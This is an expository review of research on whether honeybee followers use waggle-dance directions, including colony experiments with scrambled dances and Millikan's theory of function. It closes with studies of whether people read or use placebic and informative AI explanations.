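A forager spends more time and energy checking her own site when it is farther away. Wray, Klein and Seeley (2012), in *Honey bees use social information in waggle dances more fully*, found that bees trained to a feeder 1,000 m away were more likely to switch to an advertised site than bees trained to one 100 m away. This fits the rule that bees use dances more when checking for themselves takes more time and energy, but two other features of the experiment could have produced the result. The advertised site was always as far away as the bee's own, so using the dance also took more time and energy at the greater distance. The team had also kept the training food too poor for the bees to recruit others to it, and the bees may have been dissatisfied with a poor feeder 1,000 m away.

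The 2013 experiment was designed to distinguish between the rules. The advertised feeder was always 120 m away, both feeders had offered excellent syrup, and only the distance to the bee's own feeder varied. If the effort of flying farther mattered, bees from the 600 m feeder should have followed the dances more closely and switched more often.

They followed less closely in all four colonies. The results for switching are less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. Of the 131 followers from the 600 m feeder, 43 switched (33%), compared with 34 of the 155 from the 120 m feeder (22%). The cost rule predicts a difference in this direction, but the trials varied so widely that it could easily be due to chance. In two of the four colonies, the bees from the nearer feeder switched more. The experiment gives no good evidence for the cost rule, but with only eight trials it could have missed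 a moderate effect.

Grüter and colleagues conclude that their results fit "copy if dissatisfied" better. They did not vary how satisfied the bees were, so the support comes mostly from comparisons with other experiments. In 2011, Grüter and Ratnieks found that when a familiar feeder stayed empty, its foragers gradually followed more waggle runs per dance. In Wray's experiment, which used poorer training food, 40% of the bees from the 100 m feeder used the dance's directions, compared with about 10% of bees after their first dance in the 2013 experiment.

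In the 2024 study, the bees had little reason for dissatisfaction because both feeders were full again when the test began. Only one marked bee went to the feeder she had not been trained to. In the 2013 study, the bees' own feeder stayed empty, and 77 of 359 switched. The dissatisfaction rule predicts this difference, but the food supply may not explain all of it, because the 2024 test was also an hour shorter and used a different scent at each feeder.

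The two rules may also overlap. Al Toufailia, Grüter and Ratnieks found in unpublished work that bees give up a distant feeder sooner than a near one when it stops providing food. A long flight to an empty feeder wastes time and energy, which may lower a bee's satisfaction. An experiment that varied distance and food quality independently could show whether distance has any effect of its own.

Bees that switched feeders in 2013 changed their behavior suddenly before they switched. They followed the last dance before reaching the new feeder for 65% more runs than the dance before it, although the two dances were only about six minutes apart on average. From the fifth-last dance to the second-last, the number of runs had risen by only 16%. The researchers interpret the jump as a rapid change in motivation. They also suggest that a bee may learn the vector only from the last dance, since the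 number of dances she had followed earlier made no difference to how long she followed the last one.

Some of the jump could arise without a change in motivation. Suppose the number of runs a bee follows varies at random from dance to dance, and she finds the new feeder only when she happens to follow for long enough. The last dance she followed before arriving would then always be one she had followed for a long time. Comparing her with bees that never switched does not rule this out, because those bees may not have followed any dance for long enough. Under either explanation, long following is associated with using the directions, but only the researchers' explanation implies that the bee had decided to switch beforehand.

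In the 2020 study, bees that kept returning to their empty feeder were slower to find the full one. Each dance they followed did less to speed their discovery of the full feeder, and the time they lost on return trips did not account for the delay. This weaker effect of the dances suggests that the bees were not trying to obtain directions. They might have been following to learn whether food of the familiar kind was available.

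The surroundings seem to affect whole colonies in a similar way. *Beyond bee collective decision making* describes a method that takes the distances at which a colony's bees forage and estimates how much the colony uses the dance. The estimates varied considerably between colonies and were higher in complex landscapes.

### Location as backup information

In 2009, Grüter and Farina argued that a dance can trigger a follower's memory of a familiar site, and that using this memory makes sense while the site is likely to have food. Grüter told The National that the dance's location information now looked to him like "back-up". He said bees find it extremely difficult to locate a feeder from the dance alone when it has no scent and no other bees are visiting it. Some follow more than 50 waggle runs and make several trips without finding the food.

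The argument combines two claims. The first is that followers seldom act on the directions, and experiments support this for experienced foragers with a good site. The second is that the directions are seldom enough to find food. Grüter's evidence for this is that few recruits land on unscented feeders. But Riley's radar tracks show that recruits can fly in the danced direction and still miss the feeder, so a bee that fails to land may have used the directions.

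Axel Brockmann and Moushumi Sen Sarma objected in a 2009 letter, *Honeybee dance language: is it overrated?* Grüter and Farina (2009) replied in *Why do honeybee foragers follow waggle dances?* In The National's article, Brockmann and Sen Sarma point to many studies in which bees routinely follow the directions. "We do not think it is a matter of controversy," Sen Sarma says. Riley adds that his team deliberately chose a place with almost no other food, so the directions were the bees' "only real option".

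The two sides are partly describing different bees. "Backup" is a fair description of the dance directions for a forager whose own patch has failed, because in the 2013 study most bees tried their own feeder first and some later turned to the advertised one. It fits a newcomer less well, because she has no site of her own to try. The 2020 analysis shows how much the directions can matter to an experienced bee once she goes somewhere new. In Hasenjager's account, the dance is one part of a system in which scent, touch and directions serve different purposes. That account fits these results better than a ranking of main and backup information.

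These experiments cannot show how often each case occurs in an ordinary colony. The Grüter and Hasenjager teams gave their bees a known feeder and a familiar scent, which made returning easy, while Riley's recruits had few alternatives to the danced site. A wild forager may know several patches, some better than others, and may meet dancers advertising many more. In 2023, Ai and Farina still listed as an open question how often followers decode the dance and how often they rely on what they already know.

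## Colonies with scrambled dances, and the senses in which a signal works

A dance's directions can be valuable to a colony even if few followers use them, because five bees that find a rich new patch may bring home more food than fifty that go back to old ones. Biologists have tried to measure this value by removing the directions from every dance in a hive, letting the bees keep dancing, and weighing what the colony collects.

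### Making a dance point nowhere

On a flat comb, a dancer has no upward direction to use in place of the sun. If the hive is also dark, she has nothing to orient by, and her runs point in random directions. If she can see the sun or blue sky, she dances in a consistent direction. An experimenter can therefore lay a hive on its side, fit a window above the dance floor, and make the dances directed or random by uncovering or covering the window. Von Frisch scrambled dances in this way to see where recruits would land. Later researchers kept the dances of whole colonies scrambled for days or weeks.

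Followers of a scrambled dance still touch the dancer, smell the flowers on her and sometimes taste her nectar. Scrambling disrupts only the information about location, and perhaps only the direction. The duration of a run does not depend on which way is up, so a follower may still be able to read the distance. Distance alone would not help her much, because food 1 km away could be anywhere on a circle more than 6 km in circumference.

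These experiments measure a colony's food rather than where individual bees go, so they can't always show whether bees used the directions. If scrambling the dances reduces the food, and nothing else about the hive has changed, some bees must have been using the directions. If scrambling makes no difference, the bees may have ignored the directions, or they may have followed them to places no better than those they would have found alone.

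### Where scrambling cost a colony food

Sherman and Visscher (2002), in *Honeybee colonies achieve fitness through dancing*, compared two colonies in California, one with directional light that bees could use to orient their dances and one with diffuse light that they could not. The colony with directional light collected more food, but the difference was statistically significant only in winter.

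Dornhaus (2002), in *The role of communication in the foraging process of social bees*, ran a similar comparison in three habitats, with two hives in each. All the combs lay flat, and a window let the bees orient for two days, then stayed covered for two days, and so on. Daily changes in a hive's weight mostly reflect how much nectar came in. The medians were:

| Habitat | Directions available | Directions scrambled |
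|---|---|---|
| Dry deciduous forest, India | +5 g | −65 g |
| Farmland and meadows, Germany | 0 g | −40 g |
| Shrubland, Spain | −60 g | −75 g |

All three medians were higher with directions than without, but only the Indian difference was statistically significant. In India, scrambling the dances cut the number of days on which a hive gained weight to a seventh. A longer German trial, from May to September, showed no effect. But daily weight changes in that trial ranged from a loss of 630 g to a gain of 710 g, and Dornhaus accepts that it could have missed a small benefit.

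Dornhaus also counted the bees that left the hives. In India the median was 759 per hour with directions and 699 without, a difference well within chance. The bees left about as often when the dances were scrambled, but their trips yielded less food. More trips brought in more food on days with directions, while scrambled days showed no clear relationship between trips and food.

Dornhaus's explanation is that food is more clumped in tropical forests. A few flowering trees, far apart, may each offer millions of blossoms, so a bee benefits greatly from knowing where they are. To measure clumping, Dornhaus mapped the places that dances indicated and divided the average distance between neighbouring sites by the distance expected if the sites were scattered at random. A ratio of 1 means random scatter, and a lower ratio means clumping. The Indian site averaged 0.53, and tropical sites had lower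 ratios than temperate ones overall. However, the maps come from the dances themselves, and recruitment sends bees to the same patches, so some of the clumping could be a result of bees using dances more in the tropics rather than the cause.

### Bees that remember yesterday's directions

Researchers who switch a colony back and forth between dances with directions and scrambled dances can credit nectar to the wrong condition. For example, a bee might follow a dance on Monday, the last day with directions, and find a good patch. If she returns to it on Tuesday and Wednesday, when the dances are scrambled, the researchers credit her nectar to the scrambled condition.

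*Dancing Bees Improve Colony Foraging Success as Long-Term Benefits Outweigh Short-Term Costs* (Schürch and Grüter, 2014) used a simulation to estimate how much this matters. The standard colony had 30 scouts, which searched for food, and 270 recruits, which mostly waited for dances. A dance with directions had a 25% chance of recruiting a bee to the patch. A scrambled dance still sent a bee out, but she had to search for herself. When a colony stayed in one condition for 48 days, directions raised its food intake by 2.5% where patches were dense and by 21.6% where they were sparse. When the colony switched every two or three days, the benefit was undetectable at high and medium density, and only about 5% where patches were sparse. An experiment like Dornhaus's could therefore miss a real benefit.

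Nürnberger, Steffan-Dewenter and Härtel (2017), in *Combined effects of waggle dance communication and landscape heterogeneity*, moved 24 colonies among eight agricultural landscapes near Würzburg, Germany, so that foragers' memories of one site were of little use at the next. They changed sites every fourth day, always by at least 10 km. Scrambling the dances had no significant effect on the hives' weight, but it reduced the pollen they collected by 40%.

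The team concludes that directions help bees to gather pollen more than nectar, but the difference may also come from the timing of the measurements. The team collected pollen on the first day at each site, when no bee knew the area, and analysed weight changes over the following days, when many bees would have found food on their own. The team also tried to restore the directions in a third group of hives with a small window, but this did not fully succeed, so the comparison was between scrambled hives lying on their sides and other hives standing upright. The researchers cannot rule out that flat combs affect pollen collection in some other way.

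Directions may also change what a colony collects without changing how much. *Dance Communication Affects Consistency, but Not Breadth, of Resource Use* (2014) found that colonies with impaired dances gathered as many types of pollen per day as other colonies, but more often brought in rare, new types instead of keeping to the same ones.

### Colonies that did better without directions

The other way to deal with memory is to scramble the dances until few bees remember anything from before. I'Anson Price, Dulex and colleagues (2019) did this in Switzerland, in *Honeybees forage more successfully without the dance language in challenging environments*. Tayag reports in *Waggle Dance* that the team filmed eight colonies for 12 to 18 days and weighed the hives daily. According to Mainz University's *Honeybees' waggle dance no longer useful in some cultivated landscapes* (2019), a bee typically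 forages only in the last 18 days of her life, so few of the bees foraging at the start would have outlived the longest treatment.

The colonies with scrambled dances did better, although by Schürch and Grüter's reasoning a long treatment should have revealed a benefit of intact dances that short ones had hidden. According to Mainz University, the scrambled colonies produced 29% more honey over the 18 days. Their foraging flights lasted eight minutes longer, and the mass of bees leaving in the morning was 23% higher. The longer flights may account for part of that 23%, because the team estimated the morning exodus from the drop in a hive's weight, and if each bee stays out longer, more bees are away at any one time.

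The bees in the scrambled colonies also followed dances less as time went on. I'Anson Price and colleagues think that this explains their success. A bee that waits in the hive for a dance is not collecting food, and bees that had given up on dances went out sooner. In simple terms, and leaving aside differences in the quality of the food, waiting for directions pays if:

time spent waiting < time saved per trip × number of trips to the patch

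Suppose that a bee waits 40 minutes for a dance. Flights without directions were eight minutes longer, so if directions save her that much on each trip, she makes up the wait after five trips. Christoph Grüter, a member of the team, gives the example of a large apple tree in full bloom, where she would make up the wait many times over. A few flowers on balconies or roadsides might be empty before the fifth trip.

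Similarly, in the team's simulation, colonies whose bees waited for dances collected less under poor conditions than colonies whose bees foraged without social information. Lost time could therefore explain the difference, but the simulation does not show that it did in the eight real hives.

If bees gradually stopped following scrambled dances, some of them had probably been trying to use the directions, because a bee that needs only a prompt to leave the hive has no obvious reason to prefer an accurate dance. Grüter suggests that after a while the bees "become aware that something is wrong". They may not need to judge the dance, since a bee that keeps following dances and failing to find food could learn to follow them less. Scrambled dances might also be physically harder to follow, but that should have put bees off from the first day.

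### What could reconcile the results

The waiting-time account suggests that directions help when food is hard for a bee to find alone and is rich and lasting enough to justify the wait. Flowering trees in an Indian forest meet both conditions. Bees can find a rich field of rapeseed next to the hive without help, while thinly scattered garden flowers are hard to find but offer so little food that dancing for them is hardly worthwhile.

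This also resolves an apparent conflict between the two simulations. One found that directions help most when food is sparse, and the other found that waiting for them hurts in poor conditions. In the standard version of Schürch and Grüter's model, patches were about 100 m wide and lasted up to two weeks, so each was a good find even when patches were sparse. An environment can also be poor because no patch is worth many trips, and a bee there may wait a long time for a dance that does her little good.

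The field evidence for this account is mixed. *Beyond bee collective decision making* reports that colonies use dances more in varied landscapes, such as gardens and unmanaged land, than among large uniform fields, and says it is too simplistic to conclude that the dance is maladaptive in man-made environments. But Nürnberger and colleagues found that scrambling did no more harm in varied landscapes, though they had expected it to. Both findings could be right, because bees might use directions more in some places without gaining more from them. The experiments also used few colonies (two or eight), so differences between hives could be mistaken for effects of the landscape.

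Summaries of this research disagree. Hasenjager and colleagues wrote in 2020 that removing the directions only rarely harms a colony's foraging, whereas *Beyond bee collective decision making* says that in most cases it made foraging less effective. Ellouise Leadbeater co-wrote both. The disagreement may come partly from different ways of counting losses. Dornhaus's table contains one loss if only statistically significant results count, and three if nonsignificant losses also count.

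### Dancers that respond to their followers

All these experiments changed what followers could get from dancers. Two studies published in 2026 changed what dancers got from followers.

Lin and colleagues found that dances become less precise when there are fewer bees on the dance floor. To test whether the cause was a lack of followers or just an emptier comb, they kept the number of bees constant but replaced some with bees less than three days old, which do not follow dances. When these young bees made up 41% of the bees present, the dancers' runs varied more in direction, though not in duration. Direction also varied more when dancers had the same number of followers as before, about three each, but fewer bees to draw them from.

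The researchers attribute this to dancers walking around in search of an audience. When bees were scarce, dancers covered more ground between waggle runs and often started the next run on a new piece of comb, where it is harder to repeat the same movement exactly. The imprecision would then be a side effect of searching, not an adjustment of the message. In UC San Diego's *Bee Dancing is Better with the Right Audience*, James Nieh, one of the researchers, compares the dancers to street musicians who have to work to hold a thinning crowd. The average duration of a run did not change significantly, so the dances indicated much the same distance, but less consistently. The link to followers is weaker in the experiment with young bees, where a dancer's number of followers did not predict how much her runs varied.

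In the other study, *Honey bees increase recruitment effort when dance information is honest*, Oxman, Feinerman and Shafir manipulated what happened to a dancer's recruits. One bee always found syrup at a feeder and danced for it. In the "honest" treatment, other bees that arrived there found syrup too. In the "liar" treatment, they found the feeder empty, although the dancer had described its location correctly. In the "unverified" treatment, the researchers caught the other bees on arrival, so none returned to the hive. The team then moved the feeder to a new place, let the same bee dance for it, and caught every other bee that came.

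While advertising the new place, honest dancers performed more circuits over time, unverified dancers performed fewer, and liars did not change. The researchers suggest that a dancer can assess how reliable her signal is. In *Honeybees Adjust Their Dances Based on Information Reliability* (Steigman, 2026), Sharoni Shafir adds that the system seems designed to promote honest dancers and quieten ambiguous signals. The liars do not fit this neatly, because if dancers respond to their recruits' success, a bee whose recruits found nothing should have reduced her effort at least as much as one whose recruits disappeared.

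The followers' behavior did not differ between treatments, so there is no sign that they avoided dancers that had sent bees to an empty feeder. Bees in I'Anson Price's hives lost interest in useless dances, but all the dances in those hives were useless, for up to 18 days, so a bee could learn to follow dances less without telling one dancer from another.

### Moving, informing and benefiting

The dance can work in three senses. It moves receivers if they leave the hive because of it, and this effect is its pull. It informs them if where they fly depends on its directions. It benefits its users if colonies with accurate dances do well enough over many generations for the behavior to persist.

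A signal can do one of these things without the others. In India, bees left the hive in similar numbers whether or not the dances contained directions. Scrambled dances may have prompted bees to leave, even though they contained no information about which way to fly. The experiment had no hive without dancing, however, so we can't tell how many bees would have left anyway. In I'Anson Price's experiment, colonies with readable directions did worse than colonies without them, so information can be available and still not help the colony. A past benefit can explain why bees still dance where dancing no longer helps.

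The American philosopher Ruth Millikan built a theory of function around such cases. Her *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) argues that a thing's "proper function" is what its ancestors did that helped them to be reproduced, not what it usually does now. Almost every sperm fails to fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still the function of sperm, because the few that succeeded are the reason sperm still exist.

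Millikan's *Biosemantics* (1989) applies the theory to signals, including the bee dance. What a signal represents depends on the receivers that use it. Bees dance because dances help followers in a way that depends on food being in the place indicated. The dance therefore represents the food's location, even if most followers on a given day fly elsewhere.

By this argument, the dance may still be for giving directions even if few followers use them. But rare use is not evidence for that function either, and one still has to show that directions helped colonies often enough in the past. Dornhaus's Indian result is useful here because most honeybee species live only in the tropics and their common ancestor probably danced in Asian forests. However, it comes from a modern test with European honeybees in two hives, so it shows that directions can help colonies in such a place, not that they did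 when the dance evolved.

A signal can also have a proper function without being beneficial now. I'Anson Price and colleagues suggest that people may have created environments to which the dance is poorly adapted. The dance would not help a colony in such an environment, but on Millikan's account its function would still be to direct bees to food.

### Do signals inform or only influence?

Biologists have a related dispute about animal signals in general. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed that communication is one animal controlling another, usually by exploiting senses that evolved for other purposes. Drew Rendall, Michael Owren and Michael Ryan developed this idea in *What do animal signals mean?* (2009). In Mann's summary, they hold that information is an insubstantial metaphor that explains nothing and often misleads. A young monkey's scream, for instance, is loud and abrupt,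 and such sounds startle mammals and hold their attention. This can explain the scream's effect without assuming that it contains a message.

Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and colleagues replied in *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication* (2010) that receivers' responses depend on both the information they get from a signal and what they already know, so the signal's physical force cannot fully explain those responses. In Seyfarth and Cheney's earlier work, vervet monkeys ran into trees when they heard recorded alarm calls for leopards and looked up when they heard those for eagles, although there was no predator to see.

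"Influence" describes what happens when an experienced forager follows a dance and then flies to her old site, but it poorly describes what happens to a newcomer. The dance may influence her to fly 200 m east, but to explain why she finds food there, we also need the fact that the angle of the run, together with the sun's position, corresponds to the food's direction. Scrambling destroys that correspondence and leaves the dancer's movements, warmth and smell much as they were. If the dance only pushed bees out of the hive, the Indian colonies should have collected as much food on scrambled days as on other days.

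Mann regards information and influence as compatible. If sender and receiver have conflicting interests, a signal may evolve to manipulate the receiver. Bees in a colony share an interest in finding food, so selection should favour dances that help receivers fly accurately. Information can then be defined precisely as how much the signal narrows down where receivers go.

J. B. S. Haldane and Helen Spurway made the first such measurement in 1954, using von Frisch's data. They assumed that bees without information would scatter evenly around the hive, and that recruits would cluster around the danced direction in a bell curve. If *σ* is the standard deviation of that curve in degrees, then:

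information per dance (in bits) = log₂(360 / σ) − log₂(√(2πe))

With a *σ* of 14.7°, a recruit receives about 2.5 bits, roughly as much as being told which sixth of the compass to search.

The assumption that uninformed bees scatter evenly suits newcomers but not experienced foragers, most of which fly to a site they know whatever the dance indicates. In the 2013 feeder experiment, 12% of followers flew as directed after their first dance. Suppose that 12% of all followers do so and the other 88% go where they would have gone anyway. The average over all followers is then at most 0.12 × 2.5 = 0.3 bits. The dance contains the same directions in both calculations, but how much information it transmits, in Mann's sense, depends on which bees follow it.

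### What keeps the directions accurate

Dancers still give accurate directions, which may seem puzzling if few followers use them. Natural selection does not maintain a behavior that takes effort and brings no benefit, so one might expect dances to have become vaguer over time.

One reply is that selection depends on how much food the colony gains, not on how many followers use the directions. Bees that reach a new site nearly always get there by following dances, and Schürch and Grüter note that foragers often return to a site for days, sometimes for up to three weeks. Even if following a dance rarely leads a bee to a new site, one success can therefore bring in food long afterwards. This reply works only where directions raise the colony's overall intake, and several of the scrambling experiments failed to show that they do.

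Bees also dance when a colony splits. Scouts from the departing swarm dance to indicate possible nest sites, and a poor choice could kill the swarm. Mann notes that several lines of evidence suggest the dance originally evolved for choosing nest sites. If so, its use in swarms could keep the directions accurate even if foragers hardly ever used them. This may be the strongest reply, because it does not depend on how much foragers gain.

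The dance is also only modestly accurate, so there is less accuracy to explain. Roger Schürch told Discover Magazine that most followers will end up somewhere near the food and that "probably the dance is good enough". Being this accurate may take a dancer little extra effort, since she has to remember the direction anyway to return to the food herself.

Alternatively, the directions may no longer help colonies in some places. Dornhaus points out that a species does not adapt at once when it moves to a new habitat, so bees in temperate regions may have kept a skill that served their tropical ancestors. If this were the full explanation, one would expect dances to be less precise in populations that have long lived where directions bring no benefit.

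The 2026 studies show that accuracy depends on more than evolution. If the dancers in Oxman's experiment are typical, bees dance more when their recruits find food, so a colony will contain more dancing for real food sources even if followers cannot tell reliable dancers from unreliable ones. Lin's results suggest that followers' behavior can also make dances less accurate. In a landscape where directions are of little use, bees may stop following dances, as they did in I'Anson Price's scrambled hives. Dancers would then spend more time looking for an audience and give less precise directions, which would give the remaining followers even less reason to stay. This decline could happen within one summer, and researchers could look for it by measuring how much waggle runs vary before and after several weeks of poor foraging.

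## AI explanations that say nothing or go unread

In the 1970s psychologists gave people reasons that contained no information, roughly as scrambling a honeybee's dance removes its directions. Researchers now call an AI explanation placebic if it has the form of an explanation but tells the reader nothing new. Comparing a placebic explanation with no explanation tests whether people respond to the mere presence of one, and comparing it with an informative explanation tests whether they use the content.

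### An empty reason at the photocopier

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested 120 people at a library photocopier at the City University of New York. Just before each person paid, an experimenter asked to use the machine first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", which is why anyone uses a photocopier. The rest heard a real reason with the request, "because I'm in a rush". The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if more.

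| | Request only | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small favour** | 9 of 15 agreed (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| **Large favour** | 6 of 25 agreed (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

For a small favour, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points, and the real reason raised it barely more. For a large favour, the empty reason made no difference, while the real reason raised agreement by 18 points, just short of statistical significance. Langer and colleagues explain that people have learned a script in which a request with a reason should be granted, and they follow it without attending to the reason until the favour is large enough to make them think.

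The numbers are small for such a broad idea. After the empty reason, 14 of 15 people agreed, compared with 9 of 15 after no reason, a difference of only five people. That left a real reason almost no room to do better, so the near-tie between 93% and 94% is weak evidence that people ignored what the reason said.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) makes a related criticism in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*. He calculates that the 33-point effect is only just over two standard errors from zero. The theory also requires the empty reason to work better for small favours than for large ones. The estimated difference is again 33 points, but its standard error is 19, so it could easily be due to chance.

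Popular accounts often leave out the large favours. Gelman cites a 2023 business book that treats "because" as a magic word and says the meaningless reason worked as well as the valid one. When small and large favours are combined, 37.5% of people agreed to the request with no reason, 50% with the meaningless reason and 62.5% with the valid one.

*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication by the psychologist Valerie Folkes, did not reproduce the original result. In one of its photocopier experiments, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick". People who responded only to the word "because" would have agreed equally often to both. Two more experiments, with 42 and 96 people, also found less agreement after reasons like "I don't want to wait" than after the requests from the original study. Langer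 and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the one most readers took from the original study.

Folkes used different wording and conditions, so these experiments do not refute the original finding either. The photocopier study's design has held up better than its result. Without the condition that gave an empty reason, Langer's team could not have told whether people responded to the content of the reason or just to being given one.

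### Empty and nonsensical explanations from an AI

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the design to AI. They asked 30 people with an IT background to use a phone app to plan a diet for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. The app, a mock-up with no working AI, recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten saw explanations that mentioned calories and nutritional values and gave the system's level of certainty.

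| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations** | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| **Chose the salad** | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The pattern resembles the one for small favours at the photocopier, but each group had only ten people, and Eiband and colleagues describe the numbers without testing them statistically. The placebic text also contained some information, since one sentence told people that they would get the best result with the recommended meal. The instructions allowed the mother to avoid salad only if this did not affect her result too much, so the sentence about the best result mattered to the decision. The four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for her, and they may have been using information that the version without explanations left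 out.

Eiband and colleagues propose that researchers who test an explanation should compare it with a placebic one as well as with none.

A placebic explanation also differs from a bad one. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, had people label 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, then label them again while seeing an AI's answers. Some people saw the four words in each tweet that had most influenced the AI, highlighted in colour. Others saw four random words highlighted, and others saw no highlighting. When the AI was right 76% of the time, average trust on a five-point scale was 2.6 with no highlighting, 2.6 with accurate highlighting and 2.2 with random highlighting. Trust in this AI therefore depended on which words were highlighted.

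With a more accurate AI, right 97% of the time, what people reported differed from what they did:

| Highlighting | Reported trust (out of 5) | Followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 6% |
| Random words | 2.7 | 17% |
| Influential words | 2.7 | 36% |

The group that reported the most trust was misled by the AI least often. These percentages are rough, because each group had about 30 people and the AI was so accurate that each person had only about one chance to be misled. But the experiment is a reason to doubt that a trust questionnaire can replace a record of people's decisions.

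Other experiments found that explanations can make people trust or follow an AI less. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect how an AI had picked winners and losers of the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than without any. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that plan from beliefs, desires and intentions, reports that even full explanations lowered trust compared with none, perhaps because they were too long or complex.

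### Learning when to claim a pension

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether people learn anything from an explanation's content. The 189 participants had to decide at what age, from 62 to 70, imaginary Americans should claim Social Security, the public pension. Waiting brings higher monthly payments but fewer years of them, so the best age depends mainly on how long a person will live, and for couples also on both spouses' earnings records.

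Everyone first practised on ten cases and saw the best age to file after each answer. One group of 63 got nothing more. A second group also got a placebic explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." A third got an informative explanation, which for the same case said that the person had a long lifespan and should therefore file later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without help, for bonus pay.

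| Explanation in practice | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Informative | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

Shymanski and colleagues compared both the errors and the bonuses, which depended on the errors. A p-value below 0.05 counts as significant:

| Comparison | Test error | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
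| Informative and placebic | p = 0.003 | p = 0.008 |
| Informative and none | p = 0.073 | p = 0.036 |
| Placebic and none | p = 0.47 | p = 0.85 |

People did clearly better with informative explanations than with placebic ones. Compared with no explanation, informative explanations led to higher bonuses but not smaller errors. The two measures can disagree because the bonus for an answer fell by a quarter of its full value for each year of error and reached zero at four years. An answer seven years out therefore earned the same as one four years out, and the bonus mostly rewarded answers that were nearly right.

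The first comparison is good evidence that people used what the text said. Both groups got text after every case, in the same place and of roughly similar length, and only the content differed. People who read that a long life is a reason to wait chose better ages for people they had never seen. The gain was modest, at about half a year, and even the best group was off by two and a half years on average.

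The placebic explanations taught people nothing, and in a further test this group's errors were within half a year of those of the group without explanations. The test measured what people had learned, with no AI recommendation to accept or reject, so empty explanations could still affect whether people accept one. Shymanski and colleagues cite conflicting results from other teams on acceptance. Pias and colleagues found that placebic explanations made people agree with an AI more often. Bingjie Liu found that they raised trust when people thought the explanation came from a human, but not when they thought it came from a machine.

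From a survey after the test, Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people found the placebic and informative explanations equally satisfying, but the evidence supports this for only one of the three ratings. Satisfaction with the AI agent was the same in both groups to within half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048). For satisfaction with the practice session and how much people felt the explanations had helped, the study could not establish either a difference or equivalence, though both ratings were slightly higher with informative explanations. Satisfaction with practice was also no higher with placebic explanations than with none, although the team had expected any explanation to please people.

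The ratings were more closely related to people's scores than to the type of explanation. People who made smaller errors in the test rated the practice session higher (a correlation of −0.39 with error) and found the explanations more helpful (−0.32). They had seen their errors and bonuses during the test, so they may have judged the explanations by how well they had just done. Satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with error. Two of the three satisfaction questions asked whether people had enjoyed the agent or the collaboration, which they could have done without learning anything.

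*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), an earlier experiment by the same team, found much the same with chess puzzles. After a wrong move, the AI recommended the best one. Some players then read a placebic explanation, which described the move as "the most advantageous", while others read an informative one, which named the tactic, such as a pawn attacking the king and rook at once. When the help stopped, scores fell by 21% in the placebic group and by 7% in the group without explanations, and rose by 2% in the informative group. The informative group again beat the placebic group but not clearly the group without explanations, and satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly. This is weaker evidence than the pension study, because the researchers discarded 44% of the test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of errors, which left 70 people.

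### An instruction hidden in the explanation

People in the pension study had a reason to read, because they would be tested. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, studied people who only had to make a decision and move on. The researchers had planned to compare ways of presenting explanations, assuming that people would read them. The data made them doubt this assumption, so they instead examined whether people read the explanations.

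The analysis covers 283 people recruited online. Each person looked at data on 15 university students, including grades, family background and tuition debts, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. Participants recorded a first choice, saw the AI's prediction, and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. One group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw which facts had counted for and against it, shown as coloured highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a written text.

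In the chart and text groups, one of the explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the 137 people who had passed an ordinary attention check in the questionnaire, 87% (about 119) did not follow the instruction.

The 87% may overstate how often people leave AI explanations unread, because the instruction was in the easiest of the 15 cases. Every participant had already chosen the right answer, and the AI agreed with all of them, so they had little to gain from reading on. Across the whole study, people spent only about half as long on the AI's output when it agreed with them as when it disagreed, so the share could be much lower when the AI contradicts them.

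Some of the 87% may also have read the instruction and ignored it. Their task was to predict what would happen to a student, supposedly so that the university could help those at risk. An instruction to give the wrong answer, placed in the middle of an explanation, looks like a software error or a trick. Ignoring it would be sensible, but the researchers would have counted that as a failure to read. They concede that they hid the instruction too well and that failing the test does not show that a person took the task lightly.

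When the AI agreed with people's first choice, they almost never changed their answer (0.68% of cases). So the 13% who followed the hidden instruction, about 18 people, almost certainly read the text and acted on it. This gives a minimum for how many people used the content in that one case. It cannot show how many others read the explanation, or how many would have used a reason that was relevant to the decision.

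### Five seconds with the AI's output

In 44.8% of cases, people made their final choice within five seconds of seeing the AI's output. The median time was 5.9 seconds. Both figures appear to include the group that had no explanation to read, for whom five seconds was plenty of time.

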